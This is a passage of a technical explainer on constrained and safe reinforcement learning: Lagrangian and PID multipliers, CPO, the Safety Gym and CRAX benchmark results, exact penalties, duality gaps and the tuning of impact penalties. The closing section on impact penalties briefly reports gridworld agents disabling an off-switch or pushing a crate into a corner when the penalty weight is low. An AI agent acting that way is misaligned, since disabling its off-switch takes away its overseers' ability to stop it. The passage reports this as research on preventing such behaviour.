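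Each upswing in cost means more harm during training. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) argued that the Lagrangian method may be unsuitable where safety matters during learning, because the value of $\lambda$ at any point may lead to an unsafe policy. Proofs that the method converges to a policy within the limit assume that $\lambda$ changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that the agent may go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

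A larger step size makes $\lambda$ respond sooner. In Stooke and colleagues' tests, increasing it shrank the oscillations and eventually removed them, but returns also fell. With a very large step size, $\lambda$ jumped between extremes from one update to the next, and the agent had little opportunity to learn the task.

Their remedy was *PID control*, a widely used engineering method whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

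$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta = \hat{J}_c - d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running total of excesses (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three constants. Setting $K_P = K_D = 0$ gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

The proportional term makes $\lambda$ depend on the current cost. For the same three batches, with costs of 45, 35 and 20, setting $K_I = 0.05$ and $K_P = 0.1$ gives $\lambda$ values of 3.0, 2.5 and 0.75. $\lambda$ is highest when the cost is highest and drops as soon as the cost is within the limit. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, so it can raise $\lambda$ before the agent breaks the limit. If the cost rises from 10 to 20 and the running total is zero, the ordinary method leaves $\lambda$ at 0. With $K_D = 0.1$,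 the derivative term contributes 1.0 and the proportional term contributes −0.5, so $\lambda$ is 0.5.

In tests with a four-legged robot and cost limits from 50 to 200, the proportional term damped the oscillations at every limit. It also achieved combinations of high return and low total violation that the ordinary method did not reach at any step size. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in one noisy task.

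No rule for setting $\lambda$ can prevent all harm during training, because the agent still has to learn what is harmful. Ray and colleagues point out that an agent with no memory of past episodes and no model of its environment must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

### A fresh penalty at every update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, avoids the lag by not carrying $\lambda$ over from one update to the next. At each update it solves a small optimisation problem for the change $x$ in the network's parameters:

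$$\max_{x}\; g^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + b^{\top}x \le d, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{\top}Hx \le \delta$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ hold the estimated effect of each parameter on return and on cost, so $g^{\top}x$ is the predicted gain in return and $b^{\top}x$ the predicted change in cost. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the current policy $\pi_k$, where these predictions are most reliable. The matrix $H$ measures how much a change in the parameters alters the agent's behaviour, and $\delta$ is the largest change in behaviour allowed.

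If the current policy has a cost of 20 and the limit is 25, CPO allows the next policy's predicted cost to be up to 5 higher. If the current cost is 30, the update must lower the predicted cost by at least 5. Solving for the update also gives a penalty coefficient for cost, which depends only on the current estimates. The coefficient is zero when the best step for reward would stay within the limit. CPO then checks the step against the data and shortens it if necessary.

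*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes CPO as the first general-purpose algorithm designed to make every policy update safe. In theory, each policy nearly satisfies the constraint. In practice, the algorithm uses linear predictions and an approximate inverse of a very large matrix, so an update with a predicted cost of 25 can have an actual cost of 30.

### Safety Gym

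Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym so that researchers could compare such algorithms on the same tasks. It has three robots. Point slides on a flat surface, Car steers by driving its two wheels at different speeds, and Doggo walks on four legs with twelve joints. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions, pressing a series of buttons, and pushing a box to a series of goals.

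The arena can contain dangerous circles on the floor called hazards, fragile vases, fixed pillars, buttons that the robot should not press, and moving objects called gremlins. Every pairing of robot and task comes in three levels, which makes 27 environments. Level 0 has no dangers, level 1 has some and level 2 has many, so 18 of the environments have constraints. The layout changes randomly at the start of every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

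The cost is an *indicator*. It is 1 at every time step with an unsafe interaction, however severe, and 0 at every other step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set $d = 25$ in their experiments, so a robot could spend an average of 2.5% of its time in unsafe interactions and still meet the limit.

Ray and colleagues measured the policy's average return, its average cost per episode and the *cost rate*, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. They acknowledged as a limitation that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

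The table gives their 2019 results, averaged over the 18 constrained environments. Unconstrained PPO, which ignores cost, scores 1 on every measure. "Violation" is the amount by which the average cost exceeds 25, as a fraction of PPO's excess. For example, if PPO's average cost were 125 per episode, a violation of 0.026 would mean an average excess of 2.6.

| Algorithm | Violation | Return | Cost rate |
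|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO (no constraint) | 1.132 | 1.094 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.24 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.331 | 0.265 |

The two Lagrangian algorithms removed about 98% of the excess cost but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. CPO earned far more but removed less than half of the excess. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that meets it, so by their rule CPO did worse. They called the result surprising because it contradicted the experiments in the original CPO paper, which shares an author, Achiam, with theirs. They attributed the result to approximation errors in harder environments.

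The averages combine very different results for different robots. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 0.565 of PPO's return with Point, 0.374 with Car and 0.054 with Doggo, and PPO-Lagrangian's return with Doggo was zero. Unconstrained PPO easily got Doggo to walk. With the two Lagrangian algorithms, Doggo came close to meeting its cost limit but accomplished almost nothing. CPO kept 0.552 of PPO's return with Doggo and exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did. Ray and colleagues warned that they had tuned the algorithms by hand, and they trained each one only three times per environment.

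### Later benchmarks

The *GUARD* benchmark (2023) produced a similar ranking. Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, while CPO and related methods kept returns high but were less safe, particularly with complex robots.

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on newer software and added two robots, tasks with speed limits, environments with several agents, and more realistic camera images. They also published a library of 16 algorithms. On the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than PPO's and its reward was 45% lower, a much smaller loss of reward than in 2019. Navigation among random obstacles was harder. Across 20 navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian kept the average cost within the limit on 14, its PID version on 9 and CPO on 8.

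By that count, PID control looks worse than it did in Stooke and colleagues' own tests. But Ji and colleagues found that the PID version's cost was far above the limit less often during training than PPO-Lagrangian's. CPO's cost also fluctuated less than PPO-Lagrangian's.

They also compared their code with earlier versions of the same algorithms, and found that versions of one algorithm sometimes differed more than different algorithms did. On a task in which a humanoid robot has to keep below a speed limit, their PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.72 of PPO's reward and the 2019 code earned 0.07, though both met the limit. Some of the low returns in the original Safety Gym results may therefore be due to the software and its settings rather than the method.

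*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far. It ran the whole simulation on graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster. This made it practical to train each agent for 500 million steps and repeat every run ten times. The comparison used eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25. In the table, "safe" is the share of the 24 task levels on which the final policy's average cost was below the limit, and "best" is the number of levels on which the algorithm had the highest reward among the safe algorithms.

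| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Safe | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts $\lambda$ after each batch | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Solves for the best constrained update, then fits the network to it | 83% | 6 |
| PPO with PID | Adjusts $\lambda$ by PID control | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the agent breaks the limit | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | Improves reward when within the limit, otherwise reduces cost | 58% | 3 |
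| PPO with fixed penalty | Subtracts cost from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 25% | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 12% | 2 |

Again, PPO-Lagrangian was the safest algorithm but seldom earned the highest reward. P3O and FOCOPS earned the highest reward more often, but they exceeded the cost limit on more tasks.

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how reliable such rankings are. With three repetitions, the number used for the 2019 results, the margin of error on a final score was about 40% of the average. With five, it was 22%. Settings unrelated to safety affected scores too. On the box-pushing task, a stricter cap on the size of PPO's updates raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from between 25 and 34 to about 81, above that of FOCOPS. When the robots had to learn from camera images, they earned less reward and had more trouble meeting the limit, and on five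 of the eight tasks no algorithm learned a useful policy.

### Algorithms from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work still tries to correct the lag in $\lambda$. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a second weight that applies only while the cost is above the limit. The total weight on cost is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\, J_c - d)}{\lVert \nabla J_c \rVert^{2}}$$

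where $\nabla J_c$ measures how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the policy and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The extra weight grows with the violation and disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit. Where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost, the correction is gentler, to avoid an overshoot. The optimal policy is the same as before, because policies within the limit pay no extra penalty.

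The next table shows the return on four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with the average cost in brackets. The limit is 25.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO with PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 23.79 (23.7) | 21.78 (22.0) | 22.58 (26.9) | 6.36 (25.1) |
| Car, goal | 27.11 (24.0) | 27.70 (26.8) | 26.67 (27.4) | 6.23 (24.6) |
| Point, buttons | 10.15 (24.4) | 9.05 (24.1) | 7.02 (25.0) | 1.39 (24.0) |
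| Car, buttons | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | 0.85 (33.3) | −1.36 (32.7) |

CSPO, Belouadah and colleagues' method, met the limit on all four tasks and had the highest return of the algorithms that did. The gap between the older algorithms is much narrower than in 2019, with CPO close to the limit on three tasks and PPO-Lagrangian's return about the same as CPO's. PID control did badly on these four tasks but well on walking tasks. On one of those, a two-legged simulated cheetah with a speed limit, its return was about 2,800, compared with CSPO's 2,000 within the same limit, so CSPO's advantage doesn't extend to every task.

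Other researchers have replaced the rule for $\lambda$. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates whatever is disturbing the cost and compensates for it. The ordinary and PID rules are special cases of this controller. In the Lagrangian formula, the best $\lambda$ for a fixed policy is zero if the cost is below the limit and the largest value allowed if the cost is above it. An algorithm that chose the exact answer each time would therefore switch between the two extremes. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the formula so that the best $\lambda$ varies smoothly, and its agents met their average limits in all six test settings.

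Another weakness of the usual Lagrangian algorithms is that their convergence guarantee typically applies to a mixture of all the policies from training, from which the agent picks one at random. If half of those policies have a cost of 5 and half have a cost of 45, the mixture meets a limit of 25 on average, but about half the picks are far over it. Practitioners instead deploy the last policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, prove convergence for the last policy by adding a penalty on the square of the violation. Their proof covers small environments and simple policies. For neural networks they report only experiments, in which the method performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

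A more recent method succeeds at the task the 2019 algorithms failed. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (November 2026) reports violation rates below 0.5% when the Car and Doggo robots navigate to goals, with returns close to the highest among the competing methods.

### What an average limit permits

Nearly all of these results concern the average cost. A policy that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode meets an average limit of 25, and so does one that incurs no cost in 19 episodes out of 20 and a cost of 500 in the twentieth. A designer who fears accidents would probably not consider the two equally safe.

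The same total cost can also come from different patterns of violation within an episode. A robot can use up its 25 units of cost in 25 brief touches, or by standing in a hazard for 25 steps in a row. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compares two paths with similar total costs, one with 8 unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most 3 in a row. The researchers regard the longer violation as more harmful and propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps during training.

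*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out the main types of constraint. The table adds the two that Ray and colleagues mention, one on large totals and one on the worst cases. The cost at step $t$ is $c_t$, the total for one episode is $C$, and the designer sets the numbers $m$ and $\xi$. The last column applies each constraint to the parcel robot, with a cost of 1 per broken vase.

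| What is limited | Condition | Meaning for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | It breaks at most $d$ vases per trip on average |
| Average at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le \xi$ for every $t$ | The expected breakage is small at every moment of the trip |
| Probability of any unsafe state | $P(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \le \xi$ | It rarely enters the corridor at all |
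| Probability of a large total | $P(C \ge m) \le \xi$ | It rarely breaks $m$ or more vases in one trip |
| Worst cases | Average of $C$ over the worst share of episodes $\le d$ | Even its worst trips break at most $d$ vases on average |
| Total in every episode | $P(C \le d) = 1$ | It never breaks more than $d$ vases in one trip |
| Every step of every episode | $P(c_t \le \xi) = 1$ for every $t$ | It never breaks more than $\xi$ vases at once |

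The worst-case measure is called *conditional value at risk*. Over the worst 5% of episodes, the average cost is 25 for the steady policy above and 500 for the other, so only the steady policy would meet a worst-case limit of 25.

A limit on average cost does restrict rare events when it is very low. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. This gives no useful guarantee for a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, but a limit of 0.01 guarantees that at least 99% of episodes contain none.

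To limit the total in every episode, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, include the remaining budget in what the agent observes. An ordinary constrained policy chooses its actions without knowing how much cost it has already incurred. A Sauté agent starts with a budget of $z_0 = d$, which changes at each step by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. Without discounting, an agent with a limit of 25 that has spent 20 steps in hazards has 5 left and can learn to be more careful. If the budget falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the task reward for the rest of the episode.

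Because the agent observes its budget, a policy learned under one limit can also work under others. Sootla and colleagues report that when meeting the limit is especially important, Sauté agents can outperform the leading algorithms of the time.

Sauté did less well in later tests. PPO-Sauté was safe on only a quarter of the task levels in CRAX, even by the weaker standard of average cost. *SteinGate* (2026), which presents a method that responds to the high end of the cost distribution, also found that PPO versions of Sauté frequently went over the limit during training. Sauté's theoretical guarantee requires an infinite penalty and the best possible policy, neither of which is achieved when training a network in practice. PPO-Lagrangian also stayed above the limit for long periods in the *SteinGate* tests. This is compatible with its 96% in CRAX, because CRAX scored the final policy, while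 *SteinGate* tracked the cost throughout training.

Limits that apply separately to each state need more than one multiplier, since a single $\lambda$ puts the same weight on cost everywhere. One approach trains a second neural network to output $\lambda$ for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes the oscillation worse than with a single multiplier. The paper's remedy is again a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately, while the multipliers take time to adjust.

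## Are a penalty coefficient and a cost limit mathematically equivalent?

A fixed penalty coefficient and a cost limit can be compared only if both apply to the same quantity, which in this section is a named cost. In theory, both methods trade reward against cost along the same curve, but a limit can select any point on it, while a fixed coefficient reliably selects only its corners.

### One set of routes, two methods

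Suppose the delivery robot can take route A, take route B or stay put, and the cost is the number of vases it breaks on a trip.

| Choice | Reward | Cost | Score with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 4 | $10 - 4w$ |
| Route B | 7 | 1 | $7 - w$ |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the option with the highest score, which is A for $w$ below 1, B for $w$ between 1 and 7, and staying put for $w$ above 7. The designer can set $w$ to any number, but the robot's cost can only be 4, 1 or 0.

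Suppose the designer sets a limit of $d = 2$ instead. Always taking A would exceed the limit, and always taking B would leave half of it unused. The best policy takes A one time in three and B the rest of the time. Its average cost is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2, and its average reward is (10 + 7 + 7)/3 = 8.

The best achievable reward rises from 0 to 7 as the designer raises the limit from 0 to 1, and from 7 to 10 as the limit rises from 1 to 4. Above 4, the reward stays at 10. The slope of this curve is the *shadow price*, the reward the robot loses per unit when the designer tightens the limit. It is 7 for limits below 1, 1 for limits between 1 and 4, and 0 above that. The slopes of 7 and 1 are also the weights at which the penalised robot changes its choice.

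For a limit of 1, the two methods give the same result, because any weight between 1 and 7 gives route B. For a limit of 2, the matching weight is the shadow price, $w = 1$. At that weight, A, B and every mixture of them score 6, so the robot has no reason to take A one time in three rather than always or never. If $w$ is slightly lower, the robot always takes A, and if it is slightly higher, the robot always takes B.

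The shadow price also depends on the units of reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, A is worth 100 and B is worth 70, and the robot changes its choice at weights of 10 and 70. The shadow price at $d = 2$ rises from 1 to 10. With the limit still at 2 vases, the best policy still takes A one time in three. But if the designer leaves the penalty weight at $w = 3$, the robot switches from B to A and breaks four times as many vases.

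### Zero duality gap

The mathematical link between weights and limits is *Lagrangian duality*. For each value of the multiplier $\lambda$, the *dual function* is

$$g(\lambda) = \max_{\pi}\; \Big[J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)\Big]$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected reward and cost of policy $\pi$. With $\lambda$ held fixed, this is the ordinary penalty problem with $w = \lambda$, because the extra term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy. The value of $g(\lambda)$ is never below the best reward within the limit, since a policy that meets the limit always scores at least its own reward. The *dual problem* is to find the $\lambda$ that makes $g(\lambda)$ as small as possible. The difference between that minimum and the best reward within the limit is the *duality gap*.

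In the route example with $d = 2$, A scores $10 - 2\lambda$, B scores $7 + \lambda$ and staying put scores $2\lambda$. The highest of the three is 10 at $\lambda = 0$, 9 at $\lambda = 0.5$, 8 at $\lambda = 1$ and 9 at $\lambda = 2$. The minimum is 8, which is what the mixture of A and B earns, so the gap is zero.

Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, showed that there is no duality gap under suitable conditions when the states can be listed one by one, even if the list is infinite. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved a similar result for continuous states and actions. Their proof assumes bounded rewards and costs, policies that can randomise, and at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. If costs can't be negative, a limit of zero fails the last condition,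 although the gap in the route example is still zero.

The result isn't obvious, because expected reward is a complicated function of the policy. The proof instead uses the *occupancy measure*, the share of (discounted) time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and any weighted average of two policies' shares is the occupancy measure of some policy. So if one policy has a cost of 4 and a reward of 10, and another has a cost of 1 and a reward of 7, every combination of cost and reward on the straight line between them is achievable. The curve of best reward against cost limit therefore never bends upwards, which means that at each point some straight line touches the curve and never passes below it. The slope of that line is a penalty coefficient corresponding to that limit.

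Without randomisation, there can be a gap between the best reward within the limit and the dual minimum. If the robot has to choose one route and keep to it, its best option within a limit of 2 is B, with a reward of 7. The dual minimum is still 8, so the gap is 1.

Neural networks can't represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues proved that if a network can come within an error $\epsilon$ of any policy, the duality gap is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, this bound is proportional to $100\epsilon$. They acknowledge that most networks in use don't meet this condition, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. They tested the theory in a gridworld where the agent could cross a safe or an unsafe bridge and had to avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap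 vanished when they solved each penalised problem exactly. It grew when they made the policy coarser by treating groups of squares as one state, and with very coarse policies the agent couldn't learn the task.

The gap can also return when the designer doesn't know exactly how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range, and the policy is judged by the worst case in that range. The gap is positive even with randomised policies, and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

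### Why the right weight can give the wrong policy

Paternain and colleagues concluded that weights and limits trace the same *Pareto front*, the set of policies for which no other policy offers more reward without more cost, and described the two problems as equivalent in that sense. Two years later, the same four researchers qualified this conclusion in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). A zero gap means that the two problems have the same optimal *value*. The best constrained policy therefore maximises the penalised score at the optimal $\lambda$, but other policies may maximise it too. At $w = 1$, always taking A is also optimal for the penalised robot, and that policy has twice the allowed cost.

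Ties like this are unavoidable whenever the best constrained policy has to randomise, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains. Subtracting $w$ times cost from the reward gives an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every deterministic policy is suboptimal under the limit, the one the penalty selects can't be the best constrained policy.

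The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy wins equally often, including always playing rock. But always playing rock loses once the opponent adapts. In the constrained problem, the multiplier $\lambda$ corresponds to the opponent. The robot needs a policy that would still score 8 if $\lambda$ could change in response, and only the one-in-three mixture would.

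This indifference, along with the lag in the multiplier, causes oscillations in Lagrangian training. Near $\lambda = 1$, the best response jumps between always choosing A and always choosing B. In the post's simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, the policy kept swinging between these extremes when $\lambda$ changed more slowly than the policy, a condition most convergence proofs assume.

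Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which fixed weights fail even more clearly. An agent moves between a centre and two regions it must monitor. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible in the centre. From the centre it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the centre. The agent solves the problem by choosing between its two available actions with equal probability, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

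Suppose the designer instead gives the agent 1 point for each step in the centre and a fixed number of points for each step in a region. No choice of point values makes the policy the designer wants the only optimal one. If both regions are worth less than 1, the agent returns to the centre as often as it can, which is half the time, but has no incentive to divide the other half evenly between the regions. If one region is worth more than 1 and more than the other, the agent stays there forever. If both are worth exactly 1, every policy earns the same.

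Little randomisation is needed. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* proved that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that doesn't randomise. With one cost limit, the agent therefore has to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

Designers may still object to choosing routes at random. The blog post notes that random decisions raise questions of accountability and explanation, for example in self-driving cars. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot wants a single fixed route, and a third route, D, has a reward of 7.5 and a cost of 2. Under a limit of 2, D is the best single route. But D beats A only when $w$ is above 1.25 and beats B only when $w$ is below 0.5, so no value of $w$ makes D the best choice. A designer who tried every value would never see the robot take D and might not learn that the route existed.

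Finding the best policy without randomisation can be hard even when the designer states the limits directly. The post shows that checking whether any such policy exists that meets a set of limits is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case. If the agent may randomise, the problem is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently.

### Penalties that charge only for the excess

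A different kind of penalty avoids the tie. An *exact penalty* charges only for the part of the expected cost that is above the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \Big[J_r(\pi) - w\,\max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi) - d\big)\Big]$$

In the route example with $d = 2$ and $w = 3$, always taking B stays within the limit and scores 7. Always taking A exceeds the limit by 2, so it scores 10 − 6 = 4. Taking A one time in three incurs no penalty and scores 8. Taking A slightly more often than that adds 1 point of reward but 3 points of penalty per extra unit of cost, so this mixture is the unique best policy. It remains so for any weight above the shadow price of 1.

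*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in P3O, one of the algorithms in the CRAX comparison. It proves that the penalised and constrained versions of each policy update have the same solutions when the weight is at least the largest multiplier. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) states a similar theorem. Both theorems include the case where the weight equals the multiplier, but equality isn't always enough. In the route example at $w = 1$, always taking A scores 10 − 2 = 8, the same as the mixture.

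The usual impact penalty applies from the first unit of deviation. The next table compares it with the exact penalty on routes A and B, using the same cost and a limit of 2 for the exact penalty.

| Weight | Charge from the first unit | Charge only above $d = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always A, cost 4 | Always A, cost 4 |
| 3 | Always B, cost 1 | A one time in three, cost 2 |
| 10 | Stay put, cost 0 | A one time in three, cost 2 |

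The ordinary penalty stops the robot from working at all if its weight is too high. In theory, the exact penalty does not, because policies within the limit incur no penalty. It can even find route D, which it selects at any weight above 1.25 if the robot must keep to one route. However, the designer has to choose $d$ as well as $w$, so an exact penalty is a way to enforce a limit, not a substitute for one.

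An exact penalty also differs from a reward for individual actions, because whether a broken vase incurs a penalty depends on the robot's average cost over many trips. The algorithm has to estimate that average from batches of experience. The argument that some optimal policy never randomises holds only for sums of rewards for individual steps, so it doesn't apply to an exact penalty.

Belouadah and colleagues point out that smooth penalties, such as one on the square of the excess, usually match the constrained solution only as the weight goes to infinity. In the route example, an excess of $e$ vases adds $e$ points of reward and incurs a penalty of $w e^2$. The robot does best at $e = 1/(2w)$, so its cost is 2.1 at $w = 5$ and 2.01 at $w = 50$, and it stays above the limit of 2 for any finite $w$.

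A very large weight harms training even when the penalty is exact. Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of each update from the previous policy's data, and they proved that the worst-case error in this estimate grows in proportion to the weight. The weight has to be above a shadow price that the designer doesn't know, but not far above it. P3O therefore starts with a small weight and raises it during each update. Milosevic and colleagues' algorithm uses the same kind of penalty but starts applying it slightly before the policy reaches the limit, and this threshold moves closer to the limit as the policy does. The aim is to stop the policy from reaching the limit too early and settling there with a poor reward.

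### Giving the agent a memory

An agent that remembers what it has done can also reach the right average without randomising. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the multiplier $\lambda$ part of the state. During training, the agent learns the best response to every value of $\lambda$. After training, $\lambda$ keeps adjusting, and the agent responds to its current value.

For the delivery robot, suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0.8 and changes after each trip by 0.4 times the difference between the trip's cost and the limit of 2. Since $\lambda$ is below 1, the robot takes A, at a cost of 4, and $\lambda$ rises to 1.6. The robot then takes B, at a cost of 1, and $\lambda$ falls to 1.2. It takes B again, and $\lambda$ returns to 0.8. The robot repeats this sequence indefinitely, so it takes A on exactly one trip in three without any randomness. The value of $\lambda$ records how far the robot is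 over or under its limit.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that this method meets the constraints in the long run with probability 1, and that its reward falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to the step size of $\lambda$. In a test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The guarantee applies to averages over a long run, so the agent can still violate a constraint for a while.

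If the limit applies to every episode, the agent needs to track the cost it has incurred. Suppose an episode consists of two identical trips with a total limit of 5 vases, and A always breaks 4 and B always breaks 1. The robot should take A once and B once, for a reward of 17. But if its state doesn't include the running total, it can't tell the second trip from the first. It can take B both times, for a reward of 14, or choose randomly each time and risk breaking 8 vases.

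Sauté RL, described in the previous section, solves this by adding the remaining budget to the state, but in theory it needs an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses a finite one. The agent observes its running total cost, and is penalized by $w$ times the whole cost of an episode only if that cost exceeds the limit. In the paper's example, two routes each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, a third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, and the limit is 4. An ordinary penalty also applies to the third route, so it makes that route the best only when $w$ is above 2.5. With the paper's penalty, any $w$ above 1 is enough.

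They proved that above some finite weight, the resulting policy always meets the limit on average cost, but it isn't necessarily the best policy that does. In the same example, an agent that chose the third route half the time would have an average cost of exactly 4 and a reward of 5.5. The penalised agent avoids the two higher-cost routes as far as it can, and earns a reward of 4 only because the example gives every route a probability of at least 0.1. An earlier version of the paper, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), shows that an infinite weight gives the best policy that stays within the limit in every episode, and notes that such a policy generally has to take past costs into account.

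*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (September 2026) also tracks a running total but replaces Sauté's infinite penalty with a bounded one. This change makes it possible to prove bounds on how much reward the agent loses while it learns and how far it exceeds its limits.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) combines a running total with a multiplier and limits the average amount by which episodes go over budget. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals, a version of the agent with an ordinary limit on average cost kept its mean cost just below the budget, but some episodes cost more than twice the budget. Limiting the average overrun instead brought it close to zero, with a fairly small loss of reward. As with Sauté RL, the designer can change the budget after training.

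## How are penalty coefficients and cost limits chosen?

In theory, every cost limit $d$ has a matching penalty coefficient $w$, but calculating $w$ exactly means solving the constrained problem first. Designers who use a penalty therefore tend to find $w$ by trial and error. Designers who use a constraint choose $d$ and let the training algorithm adjust $w$, but they still need a reason for their choice of $d$.

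### Tuning the weight by trial and error

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $w$ in their gridworlds: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300. They hid a score from the agent and, for each penalty and each board, kept the value of $w$ that gave the highest average of that score over the last 100 episodes.

The researchers could calculate this score because they had built the boards and knew what the side effect was. Designers can't write such a score without knowing which harms are possible, and if they can write it, they have less need of an impact penalty because they could put the same information into the reward or a named cost. The experiments therefore show that a good weight exists for each board, but not that a designer facing unknown harms could find it.

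Without the score, the designer can still see whether the agent completes its task. So Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high $w$, under which the agent does little or nothing, and lowering it until the agent is effective. This should reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

The gridworld experiments use a default penalty coefficient of $w = 0.67$. For AUP, the formula implies an upper limit of 1 on $w$ when reaching the goal is worth 1 point. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer earn anything on its auxiliary goals. The penalty for that last step, before scaling, is therefore the total value of those goals. AUP divides the penalty by this same total, which gives 1, so the agent receives 1 point for the goal and loses $w$. If $w$ is above 1, finishing the task earns a negative amount, $1 - w$, and the agent never finishes. The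 limit is the same on every board and for every random set of auxiliary goals, but it depends on the size of the reward. For a goal worth 10 points, it would be $w = 10$.

No similar calculation gives the lowest safe value. In the Options test, the researchers found by running the agent that it began to push the crate into the corner when $w$ was small. For two weaker versions of AUP, one without rollouts and one with the starting-state baseline, no single weight worked across all the boards. Both left the off-switch alone only when $w$ was above 1, and at those weights the agent can't finish its task on the boards with a goal to reach. The full version of AUP solved this problem at $w = 0.67$ because it correctly measured the delayed effect of disabling the switch.

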